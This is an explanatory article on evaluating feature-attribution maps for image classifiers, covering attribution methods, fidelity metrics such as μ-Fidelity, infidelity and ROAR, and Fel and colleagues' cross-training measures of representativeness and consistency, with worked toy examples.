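# Measuring the consistency and representativeness of feature-attribution explanations

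## Attribution maps and the properties asked of them

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction for a single input. They give each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score that estimates how much it mattered to the prediction. Together, the scores form an attribution map. Computer-vision researchers also call it a saliency map or heatmap, since they usually display it as a coloured overlay on the image.

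Most work on evaluating these maps concerns fidelity, the degree to which a map reflects what the model responds to. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) studied two further properties, which earlier surveys had named but not measured. Representativeness is the degree to which an explanation holds beyond the one image it was made for. Consistency, as they use the word, requires that when models contradict each other on an image, their explanations for it also differ.

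An image classifier maps a photograph's pixel values to a list of numbers called logits, one per class. For a photograph of a panda, the logits might be 4 for panda, 2 for bear and 1 for raccoon. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Attribution methods usually work on the logit of one chosen class rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. For example, a change to the image that lowers only the bear logit raises the probability of panda. Fel and colleagues use pandas to illustrate what they want from a set of attribution maps. Across many correctly classified pandas, the high scores should keep falling on the black fur around the eyes.

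### Seven attribution methods

Seven methods recur in the experiments on representativeness and consistency. Here x is the image, f(x) is the logit of the class being explained, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formulas and settings come from Fel and colleagues.

Saliency is the oldest of the seven. It takes the absolute value of the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, |∂f/∂x|, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change in its value would change the logit a lot. Gradient × Input multiplies that quantity by the pixel's value, x ⊙ |∂f/∂x| (many versions keep the sign of the derivative). Integrated Gradients uses a baseline image x₀, here an all-black one. It averages the gradient at 60 points along the straight line from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies the average by x − x₀. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 60 copies of the image, each with its own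 random noise added.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map shows where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the logit over its cells, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM++ works the same way but computes the weights from second and third derivatives.

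RISE doesn't need access to the network's internals. It blacks out random parts of the image, 4,000 times for ImageNet photographs and 1,000 times for smaller images, and records the logit each time. A pixel's score is effectively the average logit over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE produce coarse maps. ResNet-50, the network in the ImageNet experiments, reduces a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 × 7, so a Grad-CAM map is interpolated from 49 values to 50,176 pixels. RISE also draws its masks on a coarse grid and then enlarges them, so its maps consist of soft blobs. The other four methods score each pixel separately and tend to give grainy maps. This affects comparisons between maps because a small shift in fine grain can change the ranking of thousands of pixels, while a blob stays roughly in place.

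Gradient × Input multiplies by the input x, and so does Integrated Gradients when the baseline x₀ is black, because x − x₀ is then x. To illustrate the effect, consider a toy model whose input image has three pixels with values 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is black. Its logit is f = 3x₁ + 4x₂x₃, which equals 2 for this image. For RISE, suppose each pixel stays visible independently with probability one half.

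| Method | Pixel 1 (value 0) | Pixel 2 (value 0.5) | Pixel 3 (value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RISE | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Pixel 1 is black, so the two methods that multiply by the input give it a score of zero for any model. A second model with the logit 300x₁ + 4x₂x₃ would have a drastically different Saliency map but the same Gradient × Input map. On an image with a large black background, two models can therefore have nearly identical maps under these methods because of the image rather than the models. One defence of the zeros is that Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the logit of the image and the logit of the baseline (here 1 + 1 = 2), and a pixel that is black in both contributes nothing to that difference. Saliency instead measures how sensitive the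 logit is to small changes in each pixel.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that many disagreements between methods trace back to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. They report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the two methods rank the features identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

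Disagreement on that scale would be less of a problem if the correct explanation were known. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that real data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that only simulated data come close to providing one. Researchers have therefore listed properties that a good explanation should have instead.

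### Five properties

Most later discussion draws on a list of nine properties of individual explanations from a 2018 book chapter by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec. Molnar's chapter restates the list, as does *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a 2019 survey of methods and metrics by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso. Fel and colleagues single out five of the properties as the major ones: fidelity, stability, comprehensibility, consistency and representativeness (which they call generalizability). The other four, accuracy on unseen data, certainty, degree of importance and novelty, play little part in what follows.

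Fidelity comes first because an explanation that does not match the model is, as Carvalho and colleagues put it, "essentially useless". Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, notes that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction. If a classifier labels the panda a raccoon because of a bamboo stalk in the corner, a faithful map gives its high scores to the bamboo. But he also observes that, empirically, more accurate models have tended to yield better explanations.

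Comprehensibility is how well people understand the explanation, which depends on who the people are. Molnar's chapter suggests measuring it by counting the features with a non-zero weight, or by testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that attribution maps were enough for users to identify biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. One of his two hypotheses is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what the model perceives there. For example, two models may have the same map because both depend on the region around the panda's eyes, even though one uses its colour and the other its shape.

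The surveys define stability as the property that similar inputs get similar explanations when the model is fixed. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) calls this property robustness. Both surveys make an exception for small input changes that strongly alter the prediction, since the explanation should change too.

One can put a number on this property by borrowing the Lipschitz constant from analysis. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Apply this to the attribution map φ(x) in place of the model's output, and only within a small distance ε of the image:

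L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ ≠ x with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

A low value means a stable explanation. In the three-pixel example, raising pixel 1 from 0 to 0.1 leaves the Saliency map unchanged but changes the first Gradient × Input score from 0 to 0.3, a ratio of 3. Other small changes give larger ratios, and as ε shrinks towards zero the maximum approaches 4 for Saliency and about 6.3 for Gradient × Input.

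Multiplying the logit by ten multiplies L(x) by ten without changing the ranking of the pixels, so comparing L(x) between methods or models means little until the maps share a common scale. A blank map has L(x) = 0, so it is perfectly stable, but it carries no information. A small Lipschitz constant for f limits the size of the gradient, but the stability of a Saliency map depends on how fast the gradient changes from one image to the next, so a bound on the model does not limit how much its explanations change.

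Carvalho and colleagues define representativeness as "how many instances are covered by the explanation", and Molnar's chapter uses almost the same words. Both note that the weights of a linear regression cover the entire model, while other explanations cover a single prediction. Taken literally, this definition is useless for comparing attribution maps, because every map covers exactly one image. A map that highlights the eyes in one photograph would score the wrong pixels in another where the eyes are somewhere else. Some maps can count as more representative than others only if the strategy behind a map, rather than the map itself, carries over between images, and a count of instances does not capture that.

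Both surveys apply consistency to two models that perform the same task and make similar predictions. Carvalho and colleagues define it by "how different are the explanations between them", and Molnar's chapter uses the same comparison. More similar explanations mean higher consistency. Both texts add that high consistency is desirable only where the models rely on similar relationships. Two models can reach the same predictions from different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and faithful explanations should then differ. This makes the property hard to apply, since the purpose of the explanation is to find out which relationships a model relies on.

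Neither survey gives a formula for representativeness or consistency. Both say it is unclear how to measure all the properties on the list and describe formalising them as an open challenge.

### Stability and consistency in several senses

Before any measurement there is a problem of vocabulary, because "stability" and "consistency" each have several meanings in this literature.

Algorithmic stability, a concept from learning theory, is how little the result of training changes when the training set changes slightly. Fel and colleagues build their measures on it and warn that it is unrelated to the stability of an explanation when the input changes. For example, a network may give nearly the same map for two almost identical photographs, but a retrained copy of that network may give both photographs a very different map.

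"Consistency" has at least four senses. The first is agreement between repeated runs of one attribution method on the same model and input, as in an online catalogue of evaluation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. This is an issue only for methods with a random component, which among the seven above are SmoothGrad and RISE. The second is agreement between different attribution methods on one prediction, which Krishna and colleagues found lacking. The third, used in the two surveys, is agreement between models that predict alike. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) addresses this kind of agreement among models that perform equally well and differ only in their random training seed. The DFKI catalogue also has an entry for comparing models, and its stated purpose, to check that explanations reflect generalizable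 patterns and not the quirks of one model, is close to representativeness. The fourth sense is that of Fel and colleagues, whose condition applies when the predictions differ.

| Word in the literature | What varies | What stays fixed | What counts as good | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The input, slightly | Model and attribution method | Similar explanations | Input stability |
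| Stability | The training set, slightly | Learning algorithm | Similar results of training | Algorithmic stability |
| Consistency | Random draws inside the attribution method | Model and input | Identical or similar explanations | Agreement between runs |
| Consistency | The attribution method | Model and input | Similar explanations | Agreement between methods |
| Consistency | The model, with similar predictions | Input and attribution method | Similar explanations | Agreement between models |
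| Consistency | The model, with contradictory predictions | Input and attribution method | Different explanations | Consistency |

From here on, "consistency" on its own has the meaning in the last row, that models which contradict each other on an input should also have different explanations for it. Neither consistency nor agreement between models implies the other. An attribution method that returned the same map for every model would have perfect agreement and no consistency. A method that returned new random noise each time would be consistent, because two contradictory models would never get the same explanation, but it would show no agreement.

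The two senses can even lead to opposite verdicts on the same case. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* describes a loan applicant whom one model rejects, while a nearly equally accurate model approves the loan and gives a different explanation. The paper uses this as an example of inconsistent explanations. Under the definition of Fel and colleagues, the explanations are consistent, and they would be inconsistent if the two models had given the same explanation for their opposite decisions.

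## What fidelity metrics measure and what they leave out

Fidelity metrics compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, because real data contain no correct attribution map to compare it with. The evaluator removes part of the image, usually by painting it a neutral colour, and checks whether the model's output changes by as much as the map's scores for that part imply.

### μ-Fidelity

The metric in the experiments of Fel and colleagues comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They write it μF, where μ stands for a metric and F for faithfulness, another word for fidelity. It takes four steps:

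1. Pick a random set S of k pixels.
2. Add up the map's scores for the pixels in S.
3. Replace those pixels with a baseline value, such as black, and record how far the logit drops.
4. Repeat with many other sets of the same size, and compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops.

In symbols, with φᵢ for the score of pixel i and x[S] for the image after the replacement:

μF = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S , f(x) − f(x[S]) ), over random sets S of k pixels.

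A value of 1 means that the drops rise exactly linearly with the sums, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. A photograph of 50,176 pixels has about 21 trillion sets of just three pixels, far too many to try them all. Bhatt and colleagues therefore estimate the correlation from a random sample of sets and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Suppose a model has three features and the logit f = 3a + b + 0c, and the input is (1, 1, 1) with zero as the baseline. Gradient × Input gives the map (3, 1, 0). Setting a to zero lowers the logit by 3, setting b to zero lowers it by 1, and setting c to zero changes nothing. These drops equal the scores, so μ-Fidelity is 1. It is also 1 for sets of two features, because removing a and b lowers the logit by 4, removing a and c lowers it by 3, and removing b and c lowers it by 1, which equal the sums of their scores.

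μ-Fidelity is also 1 for any other weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, unless they are all equal. The map is (w₁, w₂, w₃), and removing a set of features lowers the logit by the sum of their weights, which is also the sum of their scores. If the weights are all equal, every set of the same size has the same sum, so the correlation is undefined. A model with random weights, such as (0.2, −1.7, 0.9), has learned nothing, yet its map gets a perfect score. Fel and colleagues likewise note that an attribution method can have high fidelity for a random predictor.

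The proof requires the signed gradient, but Fel and colleagues use its absolute value. For weights (−2, 1, 0), their version gives the map (2, 1, 0), while the drops are −2, 1 and 0, so the correlation is −0.65. With the absolute value, μ-Fidelity is guaranteed to be 1 only if no weight is negative.

### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced an attribution method of the same name and proposed two metrics that use only the order of the pixels when ranked by attribution score. Deletion removes pixels from the full image, from the highest score to the lowest. The evaluator plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and takes the area under the curve. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early, so a small area is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in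 the same order, so a large area is good.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also takes the size of the scores into account. Let I be a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. Then

infidelity = average of ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )².

The first term is the logit drop that the map implies, and the bracket is the actual drop. Zero is the best possible value. Setting pixels to a baseline is one choice of I, but the evaluator can also add noise or use several baselines.

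The table compares four maps for the linear model above. For μ-Fidelity and infidelity, the evaluator removes one feature at a time. The deletion and insertion areas use the logit instead of the probability.

| Map for (a, b, c) | μ-Fidelity (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
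| (4, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (30, 10, 0) | 1 | 270 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 3) | −0.93 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The second map gives feature c a score of 1 although the model ignores it, and only infidelity detects the error. The other three metrics miss it because adding the same constant to every score shifts all the sums equally and leaves the correlation and the order unchanged. The third map has the right proportions but the wrong scale. Infidelity ranks it far below the fourth map, which has the features in reverse order, while the other three metrics rank it far above the fourth.

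Deletion and insertion always agree on a linear model, because a feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are present. On real networks they can favour different methods. In the experiments of *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), RISE did best on insertion, and the paper's own attribution method did best on deletion. The paper attributes this to the metrics' different starting points. Deletion begins near the real image, where a sharp map quickly removes the main evidence. Insertion in these experiments begins from a black image, and a more spread-out map restores useful secondary evidence along the way. The paper prefers deletion for this reason.

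How pixels are removed also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval patch restored on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image instead. For deletion they found blurring unsuitable, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Removing random sets of single pixels, as μ-Fidelity does in its basic form, loses little information when the neighbouring pixels remain, so Yeh and colleagues suggest removing squares.

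Yeh and colleagues also derived which map minimises infidelity for a given kind of change. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient. For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is an occlusion map, which records the drop from removing each feature. For a certain weighting of random subsets, it is the Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the last two cases, the match holds after the minimising map is multiplied by the input. The evaluator's choice of change therefore largely determines which attribution method scores best.

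### Removing pixels and retraining the model

All of these metrics run the model on images unlike any it saw in training, so a large drop may come from the strangeness of the image rather than the loss of evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the drop was not due to missing information.

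Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure test accuracy. Lower accuracy suggests that the map found the informative pixels. On three large image datasets, Saliency, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Only two variants clearly beat random choice, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

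Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that these poor results come largely from the signs of the scores. A pixel that is strong evidence for another class can have a large negative score. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with negative scores remain and the new network can learn from them. In one example, with Integrated Gradients and 90% of features removed, these pixels left part of the object visible. Removing features in order of absolute score brought accuracy to 6% below that of random removal. This explanation fits the earlier results, since neither of the two variants that beat random has negative scores.

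Cai and colleagues prefer to retrain on only the highest-scoring features, so that higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. On three small datasets, this test consistently ranked Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and Saliency, whereas under ROAR its rank ranged from first to last. They also propose retraining only the network's final layer, which keeps the test closer to the original model and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They support the new tests partly by showing that the rankings match theoretical predictions, but this is weak evidence because researchers want benchmarks partly to test the theory.

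ROAR scores can also depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a standard dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, although neither choice used any information about a model. They then blurred existing attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the model, so a better ROAR score does not necessarily mean a more faithful map. Methods that produce soft blobs, such as RISE and Grad-CAM, may score better for this reason.

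ROAR also tests something slightly different from fidelity, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises pandas by their eyes, although the ears would do just as well. A map that highlights the eyes is faithful, but a new network trained on pandas without eyes can learn to use the ears, and its accuracy will barely fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both that features can be redundant in this way and that the retrained network is a different one.

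### From a faithful map to a general strategy

The case that fidelity is not enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fidelity score depends on one map, one model and that model's outputs for altered copies of one image.
2. A model can respond to features that are accidental or that it has memorised.
3. A faithful map of such a model gives those features high scores.
4. Therefore, a map can have high fidelity even though the strategy behind it is neither general nor consistent.

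The first premise holds for every metric above except ROAR. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight fidelity criteria, including μ-Fidelity, infidelity and insertion, in a common form. Each criterion depends on the model only through its outputs for the original input and altered inputs, and none uses the image's correct label or any other model.

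A classifier can recognise an object by its background. Petsiuk and colleagues give the examples of a classifier that detects cows by the grass and one that recognises cars by the road. A faithful map must show what the classifier used, even when that is the background, and this was one of their reasons for proposing deletion and insertion. An older test checked whether a map's high scores fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. A map that correctly showed the classifier using the road would fail that test.

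Fidelity does not distinguish accidental features that recur across a dataset from those that appear in a single image. Grass appears in many photographs of cows, so a strategy that uses it may carry over to most of the dataset, even if it fails on a cow indoors. A strategy that uses a watermark found on only one training photograph does not carry over to any others.

The argument so far also applies more to generality than to consistency, which involves two models with contradictory predictions. With small changes, the linear example covers both. Suppose three models receive the input (1, 1, 1), and each predicts "panda" whenever its logit is positive.

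| Model | Logit | Prediction | Gradient × Input | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3a + b − 2 | 2 | Panda | (3, 1, 0) | 1 |
| B: b + 3c − 2 | 2 | Panda | (0, 1, 3) | 1 |
| C: 3a + b − 5 | −1 | Not panda | (3, 1, 0) | 1 |

Models A and B make the same prediction, but their maps rank the features in opposite orders. If B were A retrained without this image, A's explanation would have depended heavily on the image. Models A and C make contradictory predictions but have identical maps. They differ only in the constant, which cancels out when one logit is subtracted from another, so it affects neither the map nor the metric. Accidental features play no role in this inconsistency.

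### The experiment with degraded models

These examples show that an explanation can have high fidelity when the model's strategy is poor, but not that this happens in real networks. Fel and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes. They averaged μ-Fidelity over 10,000 test samples, using a zero baseline and sets covering 15% of the image. They compared normally trained networks with increasingly degraded ones, which had either noise added to their weights or partly wrong training labels. Even under strong degradation, fidelity hardly changed for the attribution methods they tested. They conclude that the metric measures whether a map reflects the model's strategies, "regardless of whether these strategies are general or consistent".

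The scores for undamaged networks make it less likely that the flat line comes from a metric that measures very little. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, μ-Fidelity ranged from 0.10 for Gradient × Input to 0.91 for Grad-CAM, so it separates attribution methods. On ImageNet the spread was narrower, with 0.47 for Saliency and 0.67 for RISE. The 0.10 for Gradient × Input is far below the perfect score in the linear example, probably because deep networks are not linear and the absolute value discards the signs.

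One objection is that the flat line is not a defect, because a fidelity metric should not depend on how good the model is. If the score fell whenever the model got worse, users could not tell whether a low score meant a bad map or a bad model. Faithful maps are also especially useful for models that make mistakes. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 detected a cow. The RISE map attributed that prediction to the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep were rare in the training data. A metric that gave this map a lower score because the prediction was wrong would underrate a useful explanation.

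This objection is right about the metric, and it weakens Fel and colleagues' description of the flatness as a limitation of fidelity. But they also call fidelity essential and "a first step", and their main conclusion still holds. If fidelity should be the same for good and bad models, it cannot show whether a model's strategy is general, so testing that requires a separate measurement.

### Disagreement between fidelity criteria

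Another objection is that fidelity has no settled definition, so an experiment with one version of it proves little. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four features in which a different map scores best on each of three criteria. The model's output is 20 with all the features present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

One of the three criteria, infidelity, is computed by removing one feature at a time. The other two, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, use only the two highest-scoring features. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing those two features, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those two, and a small drop is good.

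| Map | Two highest features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first map matches the individual drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. It is also the worst of the three on the other two criteria, because the features interact. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, but with only features 1 and 2 present, the output is only 1.

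Shanklin and colleagues do not think better measurement would remove such disagreements. One can read a map as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a list of features that suffice for the prediction. Each reading needs its own test, and the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They also cite a reliability study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that common metrics for saliency maps do not measure the same notion of fidelity.

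The baseline can also reverse a ranking, as the three-pixel model from the previous section shows. Its logit is 3x₁ + 4x₂x₃, and the image is (0, 0.5, 1). Integrated Gradients gives the map (0, 1, 1) with a black baseline and (−1.5, 0, 1) with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5. If the evaluator removes one pixel at a time by painting it black, the drops in the logit are 0, 2 and 2, and μ-Fidelity is 1 for the first map and 0.92 for the second. If the evaluator paints it grey, the drops are −1.5, 0 and 1, and μ-Fidelity is 0.92 for the first map and 1 for the second. Saliency scores 0 with the black baseline, partly because it gives a high score to a pixel that is already black. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline may favour methods that use the same one internally. Bhatt and colleagues list several candidates, including the average of the training data and an input for which the model's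 output is close to zero, but do not choose one.

All this weakens the experiment with degraded models, which used one metric, one baseline and one set size. Other metrics might not have given a flat line. For example, a damaged network may assign the predicted class a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.9. Its deletion curve then starts lower and tends to have a smaller area, so the explanation seems to have improved. Infidelity depends on the square of the output scale, so it would rise a hundredfold if the logits and the map's scores were all multiplied by ten. Either metric could therefore change as a network deteriorates, but the change would reflect the size of the outputs, not whether the strategy is general.

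### Why a perfect metric would not close the gap

Even if researchers settled these disagreements and had a perfect fidelity metric, one that always correctly indicated whether a map reflects a model's behaviour on an image, it could not determine whether an explanation is consistent or representative. Both properties are relations between several models' explanations, so no score computed from one model's explanation can determine them. For model A in the table of three models, the metric's result depends only on A, its map and the image. The result is therefore the same whether retraining without the image would produce an exact copy of A, which makes the explanation representative, or would produce B, which makes it unrepresentative. The result is also the same whether or not a model like C exists, although the explanation is inconsistent only if one does.

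Averaging a fidelity metric over more images does not show whether different models' explanations agree, because a mean over 10,000 images still describes a single model. ROAR trains additional models but compares only their accuracies. It never computes attribution maps for them, so it does not measure this agreement either.

Fidelity is still needed when comparing explanations between models. If two retrained networks have different maps and both maps are faithful, the networks behave differently. If the maps are unfaithful, the difference may come from the attribution method instead. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest treating the fidelity score as a "confidence bound" on measurements of the other two properties. They give no formula for such a bound, and a correlation of 0.67, the average for RISE on ImageNet, would leave more than half of the variation in the drops for an image unexplained.

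## Comparing explanations across retrained models

Fel and colleagues compare two maps only if they belong to the same image. The most direct way to measure representativeness would be to check how similar one model's maps are across many photographs of pandas, but they point out that changes in position, size and viewing angle can make distances between maps misleading. The eyes are not in the same place in every photograph, so the maps can differ even if the strategy is the same. And if one photograph has the eyes at the upper left and another has a bamboo stalk there, a classifier that uses the eyes in the first and the stalk in the second will have almost the same map for both, even though its strategy is different.

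The comparison keeps the image fixed and varies the training data. If the explanation for a photograph is the same whether or not the model was trained on that photograph, the model must have learned the strategy behind the explanation from other photographs. Instead of the original question of how many images an explanation covers, the comparison addresses the easier question of how much the explanation depends on one image.

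Fixing the image removes the first error but not all of the second, because two models can still use different features of the same region, such as its colour and its shape. So, at least when the maps are faithful, a small distance between them is weaker evidence that the models share a strategy than a large distance is that their strategies differ.

### Algorithmic stability

The idea of leaving out one example comes from learning theory. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, studied how much a learning algorithm's result depends on any single training example. Let f be the model that the algorithm produces from m examples, and f₋ᵢ the model that it produces from the same examples without example i. The loss ℓ(f, z) measures how bad the model's prediction is for an example z. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

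|ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(f₋ᵢ, z)| ≤ β

for every training set of size m, every i and every example z, whether or not z is in the training set.

A stable algorithm cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training set,

R ≤ R_train + 2β + (4mβ + M) √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

Here R is the expected loss on new examples and R_train is the average loss on the training examples. Nobody can compute R directly, so an upper limit on it is useful. Unlike the limits in older theory, this one does not depend on how many functions the algorithm could have chosen from.

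The proof bounds how much the gap between R and R_train can change when one training example is replaced. Replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so R changes by at most 2β. R_train changes by at most 2β + M/m, where M/m comes from the replaced example itself. The gap therefore changes by at most 4β + M/m. By McDiarmid's inequality, a quantity that depends on many independent examples, none of which can change it much, is usually close to its average. The average gap is at most 2β, which gives the first term after R_train in the bound.

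The guarantee is strong only if β is very small. With m = 10,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a β of 1/m, or 0.0001, there is a 95% probability that the expected loss on new examples exceeds the training loss by at most 0.06. If β is 0.001, the limit is 0.50. If β is 0.01, the limit is 4.9, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m. They prove that this holds for several methods that add a complexity penalty to the training loss, including ridge regression and support vector machines. For these methods, β is at most a constant divided by λm, where λ is the strength of the penalty. They also warn that algorithms that simply minimise the training error are not stable in this sense.

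In classification, if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, β can only be 0 or 1, because a single changed prediction changes the loss by 1. A β of 0 would mean that the algorithm always returns the same function. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this restriction by using the classifier's real-valued output and a loss that falls gradually as the output moves towards the correct side.

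They also define weaker kinds of stability that use averages instead of the worst case. The difference is large for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Removing one example changes the prediction for a random new input with probability at most 1/m. But the removed example was its own nearest neighbour, so its prediction was certain to be right before the removal and may be wrong afterwards. The effect of leaving out an example is therefore concentrated on that example, where Fel and colleagues measure it.

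### From the loss to the map

Fel and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations. They consider an explanation good if it changes little when its image is added to or removed from the training set. But the theorem does not apply to explanations. It limits the difference between two averages of a loss, and a map has no loss because there is no correct map to compare it with. Fel and colleagues prove no generalization bound for maps. In his thesis, Fel restates the definition of uniform stability, also for the loss, and describes the measure for maps as a "relaxed version" of algorithmic stability.

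A stable loss does not imply a stable map either. Models A and B in the previous section both had a logit of 2 for the same input, so any loss computed from that logit is the same for both, but their maps ranked the features in opposite orders. Even if two models have almost the same output for every input, their gradients, and therefore their Saliency maps, can differ greatly. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function of one variable never changes its value by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 1.

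RISE is an exception because its scores are effectively averages of logits. If retraining never changes the logit by more than β for any image, and both models receive the same masks, then no RISE score changes by more than about β. The pixel ranking can still change, because a tiny change in scores can reverse the order of two pixels with scores of 1.000 and 1.001.

Pointwise hypothesis stability is the definition in *Stability and Generalization* closest to the measure for maps. It is the average change in the loss on example i when the algorithm trains without example i. Replacing the loss with a distance between maps gives nearly the quantity that Fel and colleagues want. For the loss, pointwise hypothesis stability is weaker than uniform stability and gives a looser bound on the gap. With 10,000 examples, a β of 1/m and a probability of 95%, the bound is 0.11 instead of 0.06.

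### Cross-training

Measuring the effect of leaving out each image separately would require one new model per image. Fel and colleagues leave out many images at a time instead, in a procedure they call k-fold cross-training:

1. Split the data at random into k equal parts, called folds.
2. Train k models with the same learning algorithm. Model i trains on every fold except fold i.
3. Compute each model's attribution map for every image.
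4. For each image x in fold i, measure the distance between model i's map and the map of each other model. Model i never saw x in training, and all the others did.
5. If both models classify x correctly, put the distance in a set called S=. If exactly one does, put it in a second set, S≠. If neither does, discard it.

Suppose k is 5 and a photograph of a panda is in fold 1. Models 1, 2, 3 and 5 classify it correctly, but model 4 labels it a raccoon. The distances from model 1 to models 2, 3 and 5 go into S=, and the distance from model 1 to model 4 goes into S≠. Models 2 and 4 also give the photograph different labels, but the procedure doesn't compare them because both were trained on it. If only model 1 were wrong, all four distances would go into S≠.

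MeGe, the measure of representativeness, is high when the distances in S= are small. ReCo, the measure of consistency, is high when a threshold separates S= from S≠. Both require the k models to be about equally accurate. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the accuracies were within about three percentage points of each other. After training, generating the maps takes the most compute. With five models and 4,000 masks per map, RISE needs 20,000 network runs for each ImageNet photograph.

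The sorting uses correctness as a stand-in for agreement. Two models that are both right must agree, and if only one is right they must contradict each other, so no distance ends up in the wrong set. But discarding the pairs in which both models are wrong loses information. If one model labels the panda a bear and another labels it a raccoon, they contradict each other as much as any pair in S≠. If both label it a bear, they agree, and their explanations could be compared too.

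The sorting also makes S= a selective sample, because an image enters S= only if a model that never trained on it classifies it correctly. Suppose a network recognises a photograph only by a memorised watermark. A network trained without that photograph will probably misclassify it, and the distance will go into S≠. The average over S= therefore omits many of the least representative explanations.

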